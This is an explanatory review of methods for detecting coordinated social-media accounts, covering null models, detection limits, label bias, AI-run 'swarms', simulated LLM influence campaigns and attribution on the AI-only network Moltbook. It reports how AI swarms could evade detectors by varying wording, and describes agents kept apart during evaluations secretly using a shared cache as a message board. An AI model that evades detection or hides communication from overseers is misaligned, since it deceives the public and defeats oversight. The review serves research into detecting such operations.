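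The item-virality model also fails when few accounts share an item. Suppose only two accounts in the data shared a link, three seconds apart. The model can redraw their times only from those two moments, so every artificial gap is either three seconds or zero. All 100 artificial gaps are at least as short as the real one, so p is 1 and the pair gets the lowest possible score. Such cases are common in the test data, which include only a sample of ordinary accounts, so a link that thousands of people shared may appear just twice.

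Another test ignores timing and counts the items that two accounts both shared. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues shuffle items among accounts while keeping, at least approximately, each account's activity and each item's popularity. In the shuffled data, the median cosine similarity between two equally active accounts is about 0.2 when each has taken ten actions and over 0.9 when each has taken 500.

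In the Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so an ordinary similarity cut-off would have treated them alike. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the busier pair's was above 0.9.

Silva and colleagues used these p-values to rank the accounts in nine operations by suspicion. On average, their best version ranked a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary account about 75 percent of the time. The figure was 97 percent for Cuba but 34 percent, worse than chance, for one Iranian operation. They acknowledge that coordinated accounts may affect their estimate of popularity. If an operation makes a hashtag popular, the shuffle treats that popularity as normal.

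### How strong the signal has to be

Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, distinguish detection (deciding whether the data contain a hidden group) from recovery (working out who is in it). Recovery is at least as hard as detection, so a limit on detection also limits recovery.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä call detection impossible if

$$\mu<\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt2\,n}{k^2}\right\}$$

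and easy if

$$\mu\ge\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right\}.$$

Here n is the number of accounts, k is the number that coordinate, μ is the average score among pairs of coordinating accounts, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in braces. Detection is hard between the two boundaries.

"Impossible" here means that below that boundary, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34 for every test, however much computing power it uses. (Tossing a coin would give 1.) Detection is difficult because there are so many possible groups. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000, and some of those sets will have high scores by luck alone, so a real group has to stand out from the highest-scoring of them.

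Two quick tests set the easy boundary. The sum test adds up all the scores in the matrix and works better for large groups. The spectral test uses the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest single pattern in it. Noise alone gives a largest eigenvalue of about 2√n, and a group raises it once μ(k − 1) exceeds √n.

With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the two quantities in the impossible boundary are

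$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{99}}\approx0.31\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sqrt2\times10{,}000}{100^2}\approx1.41,$$

so detection is impossible below about 0.31. For the easy boundary, the spectral test gives 100/99, or about 1.01, and the sum test gives about 1.43, so detection is easy above 1.01. At 0.31, about 10 percent of the group's pairs have p-values below 0.05, and at 1.01 about 23 percent do.

Checking every possible set of 100 accounts would detect a group with a signal above about 0.43, but there are 10²⁴¹ such sets, too many to check. For signals between 0.31 and 0.43, nobody has proved whether any test works.

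The main reason to doubt that a better fast test exists is the planted clique conjecture. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. The conjecture is that if a clique is hidden in a random network of n nodes and is much smaller than √n, no fast algorithm can detect it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no such algorithm.

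If the conjecture is true, no fast test can detect a group of √n or more accounts when its signal is far below the sum test's boundary. For smaller groups, the proof covers only very weak signals. The group in the example has exactly √n accounts, so "hard" there is best read as meaning the sum test and the spectral test both fail.

The boundaries vary greatly with group size. The table applies the formulas to three groups among 10,000 accounts. The formulas are approximations for large networks, so the figures for the smallest group are rough.

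| Coordinating accounts | Impossible below | Easy above | Group's pairs with p below 0.05 at the easy boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 5.2% |

A group of twenty accounts must be extremely well synchronised to stand out from chance. A group of a thousand can in theory be detected if 5.2 percent of its pairs have p-values below 0.05, instead of the 5 percent expected by chance.

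A signal that weak is useful only if the null model is almost exactly right, and in real data it isn't. Under the account-activity model, pairs of ordinary accounts had a median average score of 0.005, where a correct model would give 0. Because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, this error would add 250,000 to the sum of all scores. That is 35 times the sum's standard deviation, so the sum test would report a coordinated group when there was none. The spectral test would tolerate an error of this size if it were spread evenly over all pairs, but it would be more vulnerable to one concentrated in a fan club.

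Combining M independent traces of equal strength divides both boundaries by √M, because a coordinating pair's total score grows by a factor of M while the noise grows by a factor of only √M. With seven traces, the easy boundary in the example would fall from 1.01 to 0.38.

Real operations gained less than this. On average, a pair that had acted on the same item in at least one trace had done so in only 1.34 of the seven, and the other traces added nothing for that pair. Different parts of an operation also used different traces, so combining the traces diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Every operation that was easy to detect from all its traces combined was also easy to detect from at least one trace alone.

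### Twenty-six operations, four answers

The test data come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) and cover the same 26 operations that Pantè and colleagues used in their retest. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä divided the data into 199 layers, most of which hold one trace from one operation. They estimated each layer's signal from the labelled operation accounts and used the boundaries to predict whether detection would be easy.

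They also searched each layer for a dense group without using the labels. The search starts with all the accounts, repeatedly removes the one whose removal most raises the average score of the rest, and returns the set along the way with the highest total score per account. To test whether this set was denser than chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the pairs 100 times and repeated the search each time. They then checked whether the set held more operation accounts than a random set of the same size.

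| Null model | Easy layers, of 199 | Layers with a significantly dense group | Layers where that group held more operation accounts than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-virality | 72 (36%) | 184 | 84 |
| Account-activity | 107 (54%) | 190 | 112 |
| Uniform-account | 162 (81%) | 192 | 143 |
| Uniform-modality | 168 (84%) | 181 | 127 |

The theory predicts where recovery fails. In layers classed as hard or impossible, a recovery method based on the spectral test had a median F1 score of 0.04 or less. In easy layers, the median was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model.

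The method also did well compared with others in the field. Its best median for a single trace was 0.62, for reposts under the uniform-account model. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods across the same operations, and the best had a median of 0.39. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they rely on information an investigator would not have. The spectral method was given the number of operation accounts in each layer, and the earlier comparison scored each method by whichever of its clusters best matched the labels.

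More worryingly, the search found a significantly dense group in over 90 percent of layers under every null model, but in many of those layers the group held no more operation accounts than a random pick would. The groups were often denser than the operation. When Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä pooled all the traces, the groups found by the spectral method had average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's, and typically only 4 to 22 percent of their members belonged to the operation.

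One likely reason is that the shuffled data are too weak a baseline. If 20 people react to the same post within a minute, 190 pairs get low p-values from a single event. Real data contain many such clumps, and shuffling the scores breaks them up. The theory assumes that pairs' scores are independent, but Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä acknowledge that the scores are not independent when pairs have an account in common.

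In the essay *Significant community structure via statistical tests?*, the network scientist Tiago Peixoto argues that finding a network's highest clustering score significant does not make the particular groups behind that score significant. Panayiotou and colleagues also found that a cluster's cohesion, meaning how often its members reposted the same things, had little to do with how many of them belonged to an operation. In the Egyptian and Emirati operation, the largest one-minute clusters consisted almost entirely of operation accounts but had low cohesion.

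The choice of null model involves a trade-off. Across all layers, operation accounts scored an average of 3.43 under the uniform-modality model and only 0.37 under the item-virality model. But ordinary accounts also had positive scores in almost every layer under the uniform-modality model, because it counts everyday rhythms and reactions to news as synchrony. The item-virality model removes most of this ordinary synchrony, but it also removes the signal from any operator who times posts to coincide with a wave of public interest.

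Under the item-virality model, 100 of the 200 layers had no measurable signal. In 40 of those 100, the spectral method still found more operation accounts than expected by chance. A lack of signal under a strict null model is therefore only weak evidence that no operation exists.

### Where the labels come from

The crudest null models recovered the operations best, which is somewhat suspicious. If a null model can ignore people's daily habits and the news and do no worse, the operation accounts must differ from ordinary ones in some very simple way. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that the result comes from the data.

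Such a difference could come from how Seckin and colleagues collected the records. They had the full history of every operation account, often many years long. For comparison, they found ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates and collected up to 100 of their posts from those dates, so an ordinary account's record tends to cover a short period.

Suppose two ordinary accounts, each with a one-day record, share a link an hour apart. The uniform-account model scatters the two actions over the day, and about 8 in 100 artificial versions will have a gap that short. The pair's score will be about 1.4. Now suppose two operation accounts with five-year records share the same link an hour apart. Practically none of the artificial versions will have a gap that short, and the pair's score will be 3.6, the highest possible for a single item. The scores differ only because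 the records differ in length.

The labels are also biased. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains that Twitter suspended the operation accounts for breaking its rules against platform manipulation, which cover artificial amplification through multiple accounts, fake accounts and automation. Operations that avoided these tactics were less likely to end up in the data, so a detector that scores well on these labels is good at finding the kind of operation Twitter could already find.

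Twitter appears to have missed many accounts. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) compares 7,340 accounts that Twitter had removed with 7,973 that the study's researchers found still live and suspected of belonging to Turkish operations. The records in the 26 data sets end by 2020, and tactics may have changed since. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) reports that simultaneous posting of unrelated content was pervasive in data from 2016 but had nearly vanished by 2024, while posts on the same narrative more often appeared together.

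Errors in the labels can also make detectors look worse than they are. Seckin and colleagues point out that searching for a popular hashtag such as #crypto may bring in spammers who coordinate among themselves, and the data would label them as ordinary users. Some dense groups of accounts labeled ordinary may therefore be coordinated groups that nobody has identified.

### What a rejected null model leaves open

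The boundaries are hard to apply in an investigation without labels, because the researcher knows neither the group's size nor its signal strength. Estimates from the group a search returns would be misleading, since the search picks that group for its high scores. The boundaries are more useful for planning. A researcher who suspects that about 20 of 10,000 accounts are working together can see in advance that timing data will probably not reveal them unless they are very closely synchronised.

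Finding a group that the null model cannot account for rules out one explanation of the group's behaviour. As Peixoto puts it, rejecting a null model shows what a network is not, but the more useful question is what it is. Rejecting the account-activity model can rule out that two people were merely online at the same hours, and rejecting the item-virality model can rule out that both joined a general rush to share something. It therefore makes sense to run several null models and report which ordinary explanations each one excludes. None of the four excludes imitation between friends, who may repost each other's finds within minutes while everyone else takes all day.

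Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 300 is easy to detect once its average score exceeds about 0.16. The newsletter's 300 subscribers, asked to post a sentence at noon, could average over 3 if they post it within a few minutes of one another. The account-activity model and both uniform models would flag them, and would flag an operator's 300 accounts in the same way. Under the item-virality model, neither group would stand out, because the rush at noon would be the sentence's normal pattern of sharing. If the two groups posted at the same moments and their accounts had the same activity histories, every null model would give the same result for both.

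## What changes when the accounts are run by AI?

Coordination detectors look for accounts that are more alike than would be expected by chance. Language models make this similarity a weaker sign of coordination. An operator can use a model to make each account sound like a different person, and unrelated people who rely on the same model may sound similar enough to appear coordinated.

### Coordinated accounts that look different

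In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about "AI swarms". Its 22 co-authors include Nicholas Christakis, of the obesity study, and Filippo Menczer, who worked on the detection procedure of Pacheco and colleagues. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps persistent identities and memory,
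- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content,
- adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses,
- operates with little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Variation in tone and content makes AI-run accounts harder to detect because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, detection generally relies on improbable similarity. Agents that write their own posts, in the slang of whichever community they have joined and at their own times of day, may not show this similarity.

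Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to train swarms to mimic the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. An operator who succeeded would have deliberately made the swarm's coordination impossible to identify from those patterns.

The *Science* article argues from what the technology can do and does not test any detectors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested some in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, most of them sent in the months around the Iran–Israel war of June 2025. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to these real data, with posts written by a language model, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns.

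Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked well against campaigns that showed the pattern it looks for, but did about as well as guessing against campaigns that didn't. A detector that compares the meaning of posts, even across languages, did much better. When each campaign channel pushed its message four times a day, this detector ranked the campaign channels above nearly all the others.

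Even this detector missed quieter campaigns. When a campaign posted one vaguely worded message per channel per day, typically at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to it. A threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the channels in one such campaign would also have flagged 17 percent of the real channels. It would have flagged 29 percent of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence but none of the Israeli channels, of which there were only eight. Aggregators repeat the same news agencies, so they resemble one another without coordinating.

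The warning in *Science* is partly right. Varied wording defeats the simplest detectors, but a campaign still has to push its message, and if it pushes hard, its posts will be similar in meaning. That similarity stands out only if ordinary accounts are fairly different from one another.

### Unrelated accounts that look alike

Independent copies of a language model differ less from one another than people do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how 301 people and 16 language models answered 12 open-ended requests, such as naming any city in the world. Each model received each request 50 times under each of three instructions, always in a separate conversation. Some subjects only had to answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for differing from the partner. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

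| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies of a model agreed about four times as often as people did when neither had a reason to match, and even two different models agreed 36 percent of the time. Copies that were trying to differ still matched more often than people who were trying neither to match nor to differ. Copies that were trying to match usually succeeded without communicating, so a lack of visible communication would not be good evidence that AI accounts are independent.

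These were one-word answers from models available in 2025, and a post leaves more room for variety. Ballestero and colleagues also found that the models agreed less when given different personas. A careful operator would assign different personas, but an ordinary user might not.

Copies also share mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of two different models 0.591. The number of independent estimators that thirty copies are worth is therefore

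$$\frac{30}{1+29\times0.906}\approx1.1.$$

Yet the copies did not influence one another. On any given question, each copy's deviation from its model's average error was essentially unrelated to the other copies' deviations. The model and the question together are a common cause of the errors, and holding both fixed removes the association. To do the same with social media accounts, an investigator would have to know which model each account uses and what prompt it received.

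Even knowing which models run the accounts may not be enough to identify coordination. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct relationship between the models. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

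A shared input can synchronise agents even more tightly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to take part, and the group did best if a third of its members did. When each prompt contained a different random identifier (a long string of digits and letters), the agents' choices were much like independent draws. When all four prompts contained the same identifier, all four agents made the same choice in 91 percent of groups using GPT-6 Sol and 88 percent of those using Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices.

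The models mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. The identifier was a hidden coin, like the one behind the news and operator worlds described earlier. Also telling the models to choose at random and independently of the other agents lowered the figures only to 61 and 69 percent.

Timing had a similar effect. Some identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so those made in the same millisecond differ only in their later digits. When the target was a third, agents with such identifiers took part 95 percent of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 93 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A service that wakes all its users' agents at nine o'clock could give them such identifiers, pushing them towards the same decision as well as making them post at the same hour.

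But identical prompts don't always produce identical behaviour, and their effect depends on what they contain. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from independent choices.

### Ten million users of one agent

Consumer agents could make this kind of resemblance common. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse helps people shop, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the resulting sales (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

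Suppose that 2,000 strangers each ask an agent of this kind to post an objection to a planned data centre. The agents share a model and a default prompt, and may find the same local news story. Their posts would probably make similar points in a similar order, soon after the story appeared. A detector that compares meaning could well report a campaign. Zuckerberg's figure is a count of accounts, so it indicates how many people such a common cause could reach, but not how often it produces public posts.

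Some evidence from outside social media suggests that one model can affect many unrelated people at once. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong, 2026) describes research by Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University, who found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors rely on ChatGPT, but it does not show that they were making the same trades.

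Users of one agent are arguably under common direction when the company's default prompt tells the agent what to promote. If a company instructed every agent to praise its products, the users' accounts would be following a plan, whether or not the users knew. A prompt that asks for short answers with sources also makes accounts alike, but it contains no plan for what they should achieve together. The difference lies in the prompt's content, which outside researchers usually can't see.

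### Simulated influence operations

Simulations let researchers write the prompts themselves. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small simulation of X with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of them opposed the candidate.

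Orlando and colleagues varied how much the ten campaign agents knew. In one condition, they knew only their common goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised condition, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a ranked list for everyone to follow. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and each condition ran three times.

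| Measure (0 to 1) | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that were of teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | |
| Density of interactions among the ten | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The AI agents produced patterns that researchers associate with real operations, such as dense clusters, repeated messages and mutual amplification, although no human told them which posts to share. Orlando and colleagues stress that agents that knew who their teammates were did almost as well as agents that planned together. They conclude that large-scale coordination may not need central leadership.

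That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The paper states that none of the conditions included explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix describes the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the names alone may not explain the increase. Even in the common-goal condition, all ten agents were carrying out an order from the same source, so they were being directed from the start.

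The table also shows that most of the similarity in wording came from the common goal. Ten agents that each supported the candidate for their own reasons might have looked much the same, but the simulation had no such group. The closest equivalent was the twenty sympathetic ordinary agents, but Orlando and colleagues report only a single baseline for all ordinary agents, including opponents.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates campaigns on a much larger scale, with up to 100,000 agents. A manager that never posts sends instructions to the campaign accounts through private channels. The researchers can read those instructions in their logs, but an observer on the simulated platform would see only the accounts.

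### Detectors and their control groups

A detector of AI-driven coordination should be able to separate AI accounts that share a director from those that don't. The best-known real data set can't test this. It comes from fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and spread harmful content such as cryptocurrency scams. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate a new method in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*.

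Their method represents an account's history as a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses. It cuts the string at every pause of more than an hour and measures how much each piece differs from the one before. A classifier then compares the account's pattern of changes with those of labelled accounts. The idea is that an account's habits follow characteristic patterns of change, and that accounts in one campaign change in similar ways.

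On fox8, the method reached an F1 score of 0.94. Two older approaches, one comparing what accounts repost and the other comparing when they are active, both reached 0.99, while comparing hashtags reached only 0.34. On 32 earlier influence campaigns, the new method averaged 0.88, compared with 0.53 for reposts, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.76 for activity.

The fox8 scores are hard to interpret because the controls were 1,140 human accounts from four collections dating from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People whose posts come from several unrelated collections have little chance to repost the same things or be active in the same half hour, so the botnet's accounts stand out easily. Ariyarathne and colleagues attribute part of the older methods' success to the noticeable difference between the bots' timelines and the humans'.

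The fox8 accounts also differ from the controls in two ways, because they are run by AI and share one operator. The data contain no independent AI accounts, so a high score can't show whether the detector picked up AI use or the shared operator. A detector that recognised only patterns typical of ChatGPT could score just as well, and it would then flag every Muse user who let the agent post.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis came closer to making the missing comparison. Besides adding campaigns to real Telegram data, they simulated 100 of the channels with a single language model, Qwen2.5-72B. They based each simulated channel on its real counterpart's description, sample posts and posting habits. They kept the real messages of twenty official and state-media channels, then added ten campaign channels that used the same model.

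The detector based on meaning had been almost perfect against a real background, but it now ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it would also have flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. The median similarity score of ordinary channels was 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data.

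The detector failed partly because the campaign channels in the simulation published about 45 ordinary posts a day as cover, compared with 10 in the earlier test, which diluted their messages. The simulation is also an extreme case, since every channel used the same model and read much the same news, while real platforms mix people with many different models. Still, the detector failed in the only one of these tests where AI also ran the ordinary accounts.

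In the simulation, contagion also made ordinary channels harder to distinguish from the campaign's. When some ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began restating its claims in their own words, and none did so when they couldn't see the posts. In the runs with reworded messages, the detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which the campaign had influenced.

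A better test on real data would need AI accounts with unconnected owners, ideally accounts that run on the same model as the suspected network. AI-only social networks such as Moltbook and Chirper are one place to look for them.

### Is it AI, is it directed and is it deceptive?

Coordination, deception and control by AI are separate properties that can occur in almost any combination. Activists who organise in the open, for example, coordinate without deception. Reports of AI-driven coordinated behaviour often fail to distinguish the three.

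| Example | Run by AI | Common direction | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's agent posts under the owner's name and says so | Yes | No | No |
| A charity runs a set of labelled information bots | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person has an agent pose as a local nurse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paid staff pose as ordinary voters | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fox8 botnet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evidence that AI wrote a post can be poor evidence of coordination. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's study, a classifier that looked at short sequences of characters could tell the simulated channels' posts from real ones about 96 percent of the time when shown one of each. That is good evidence about who wrote the text, but the result applied equally to simulated channels that had no director.

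Accounts can also be run by AI to varying degrees. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns risks in Africa, recommends measuring how swarm-like an operation is on several scales, because campaigns can combine AI agents with human strategists, influencers and local-language specialists. Olejnik and colleagues describe AI text that somebody else has shaped being posted from real people's accounts. A test for automated accounts would not flag these accounts, although their posts have a common source.

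Using AI doesn't by itself make an account deceptive, because deception depends on what the audience is led to believe. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could widen civic participation, for instance by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language, if users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone.

Common direction is the hardest of the three to establish, and AI agents complicate it further because they can coordinate without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had related tasks and a shared storage space but did not know that other agents existed. One model's agents coordinated through the storage in 50 of 50 trials, but in only 1 of 50 after the researchers deleted an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. The paper also describes an incident in July 2026 in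 which agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during evaluations found traces of one another in a shared software cache and used it as a message board. Investigators who found such a group would be right to say that its members were coordinating, but they would not find a person who had ordered it.

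## What have studies of AI-only social networks shown?

AI-only social networks have AI accounts that belong to many different people, which the fox8 data lacked. Researchers have closely studied two of these networks, Moltbook and Chirper. Most want to know whether the agents influence one another, but on Moltbook they first had to ask whether the agents were writing their own posts.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and invented a secret language. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and concluded that agents "spontaneously" developed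 governance and organised religion within three to five days.

There were early reasons to doubt that Moltbook was AI-only. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found a database that gave outsiders full read and write access. The database held login keys for 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 people. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

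### Reading the clock

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a schedule on which they check the site and decide whether to post. Moltbook initially instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent to post at any time.

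The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of 4 hours give a CoV of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 55,932 agents active in the first 14 days, 9,838 had posted the required five times. Of these, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

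Li also identified the first agent to post on each of six viral themes, including the religion and the secret language, and none was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was in between and two could not be classified. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only 15.3 percent of agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time.

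All six themes also became rarer after a shutdown of the site, and Li treated a drop of more than half as a sign that a theme depended on people. But the second-largest drop, by a factor of 3.9, was in posts using the phrase "my human". Li attributes these posts to Moltbook's own instruction file, which had suggested them.

### What else makes an agent irregular

An agent may wake up on schedule and decide not to post. Suppose that nobody interferes with an agent and that it posts on each visit with probability p. Its CoV is then

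$$\sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent that posts on one visit in five has a CoV of 0.89, and its CoV drops below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three visits in four. The measure therefore partly reflects how active an agent is. The agents that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, against 5.0 for the human-influenced agents. The 11.3 figure is odd, because an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit can post only about six times a day.

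In this simple model the CoV never exceeds 1, but in practice it can be higher. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to show that the recommended gap between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's 14 days. An agent that followed the instructions exactly, posting every four hours for two days and then every half hour for two days, would have a CoV of about 1.2 and be counted as human-influenced.

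Scripts that post in bursts are irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their 40-day study, and 99 were irregular. They took this as a sign of automation because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest agent had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li took a high CoV as evidence of human prompting, but counted only posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments.

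The regularity of an agent's timing may also depend on its software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared how AI agents request web pages and found that the intervals between requests varied much more for ChatGPT than for Gemini. These requests were made within a browsing session, so they show only that some automated systems are naturally less regular than others.

### The shutdown

Li did not know for certain whether any given post was prompted, so the main check on the method was a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for reasons unrelated to the question. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login. Owners had to log their agents in again, and Li reasoned that those who were actively prompting their agents would do so first. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart,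 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with a reported 36.9 percent overall.

The 36.9 percent figure doesn't match the 54.8 percent reported elsewhere in the paper, and Li doesn't explain the difference. Earlier versions of the analysis covered ten days and found less human influence, so the lower figure may be left over from one of them. Using 54.8 percent as the baseline would cut the gap from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

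More seriously, the shutdown itself makes returning agents look irregular. Li removed only gaps shorter than one second, so any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap. An agent with 30 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.35. Agents that joined after the restart have no such gap, so the early returners would tend to look human-prompted even if nobody had prompted them. Repeating the comparison without that gap would show how much of the result depends on it.

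Li also counts two opposite patterns as support for the method. In one passage, human-prompted agents return first because every login needs a person. In another, the share of autonomous agents rises from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after it, because heartbeat agents could resume before people did, without a manual login. If either result would have confirmed the method, the shutdown was a weak test of it.

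Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are 68 hours apart, and a start one day later, on 1 February, would give 44 hours. Either way, the site should have been down throughout 2 February, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,899 posts that day.

### Is attribution possible at all?

Li had expected two other signals to back up the timing. One was content, such as advertising or phrases suggesting that the agent had completed an assigned task. The other was the profile of the owner's X account, such as whether it had any followers. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

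Li concludes that the signals capture different dimensions of human influence, which is possible, since an owner could schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But the result would be the same if one or more of the signals were unrelated to human influence, and the paper introduces them as signals that "should correlate with human influence". Li does find that groups of similar posts from mostly irregular authors read less naturally, but spam scripts would produce that pattern too.

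The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, the institute called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous" because people could influence posts through several channels that the platform's design could not block. Li argues that attribution is nonetheless tractable with the right tools.

Li is right in principle. Running some agents with prompting and others without it would show whether timing can separate them, and Li recommends such a study. For the existing records, though, the institute's position seems better supported. Price and colleagues also decline to say who or what was behind the posts.

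The distinction between autonomous and human-influenced agents is also blurry. An agent that posts strictly on schedule still follows a personality file that its owner can edit and a checklist that the platform wrote. An owner who writes "you are a prophet" into the file influences the resulting sermons as much as one who asks for a sermon at noon, but only the second owner's request would change when the agent posts.

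Some themes may arise without direction from the agents' owners. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, which then wrote posts much like the others. Many Moltbook agents run on Claude, and copies of Claude tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to one another, so the shared model could explain why the posts about consciousness are alike.

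The comments provide better evidence of common control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 percent of those Li collected in the initial period. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and almost all of their activity fell on 5 February. Four unrelated scripts monitoring the same feed could also produce short gaps, but they would be unlikely to start and stop together. The 32 percent share may not hold for all comments, because Li's collection contains only 11.6 percent of those posted over the 14 days.

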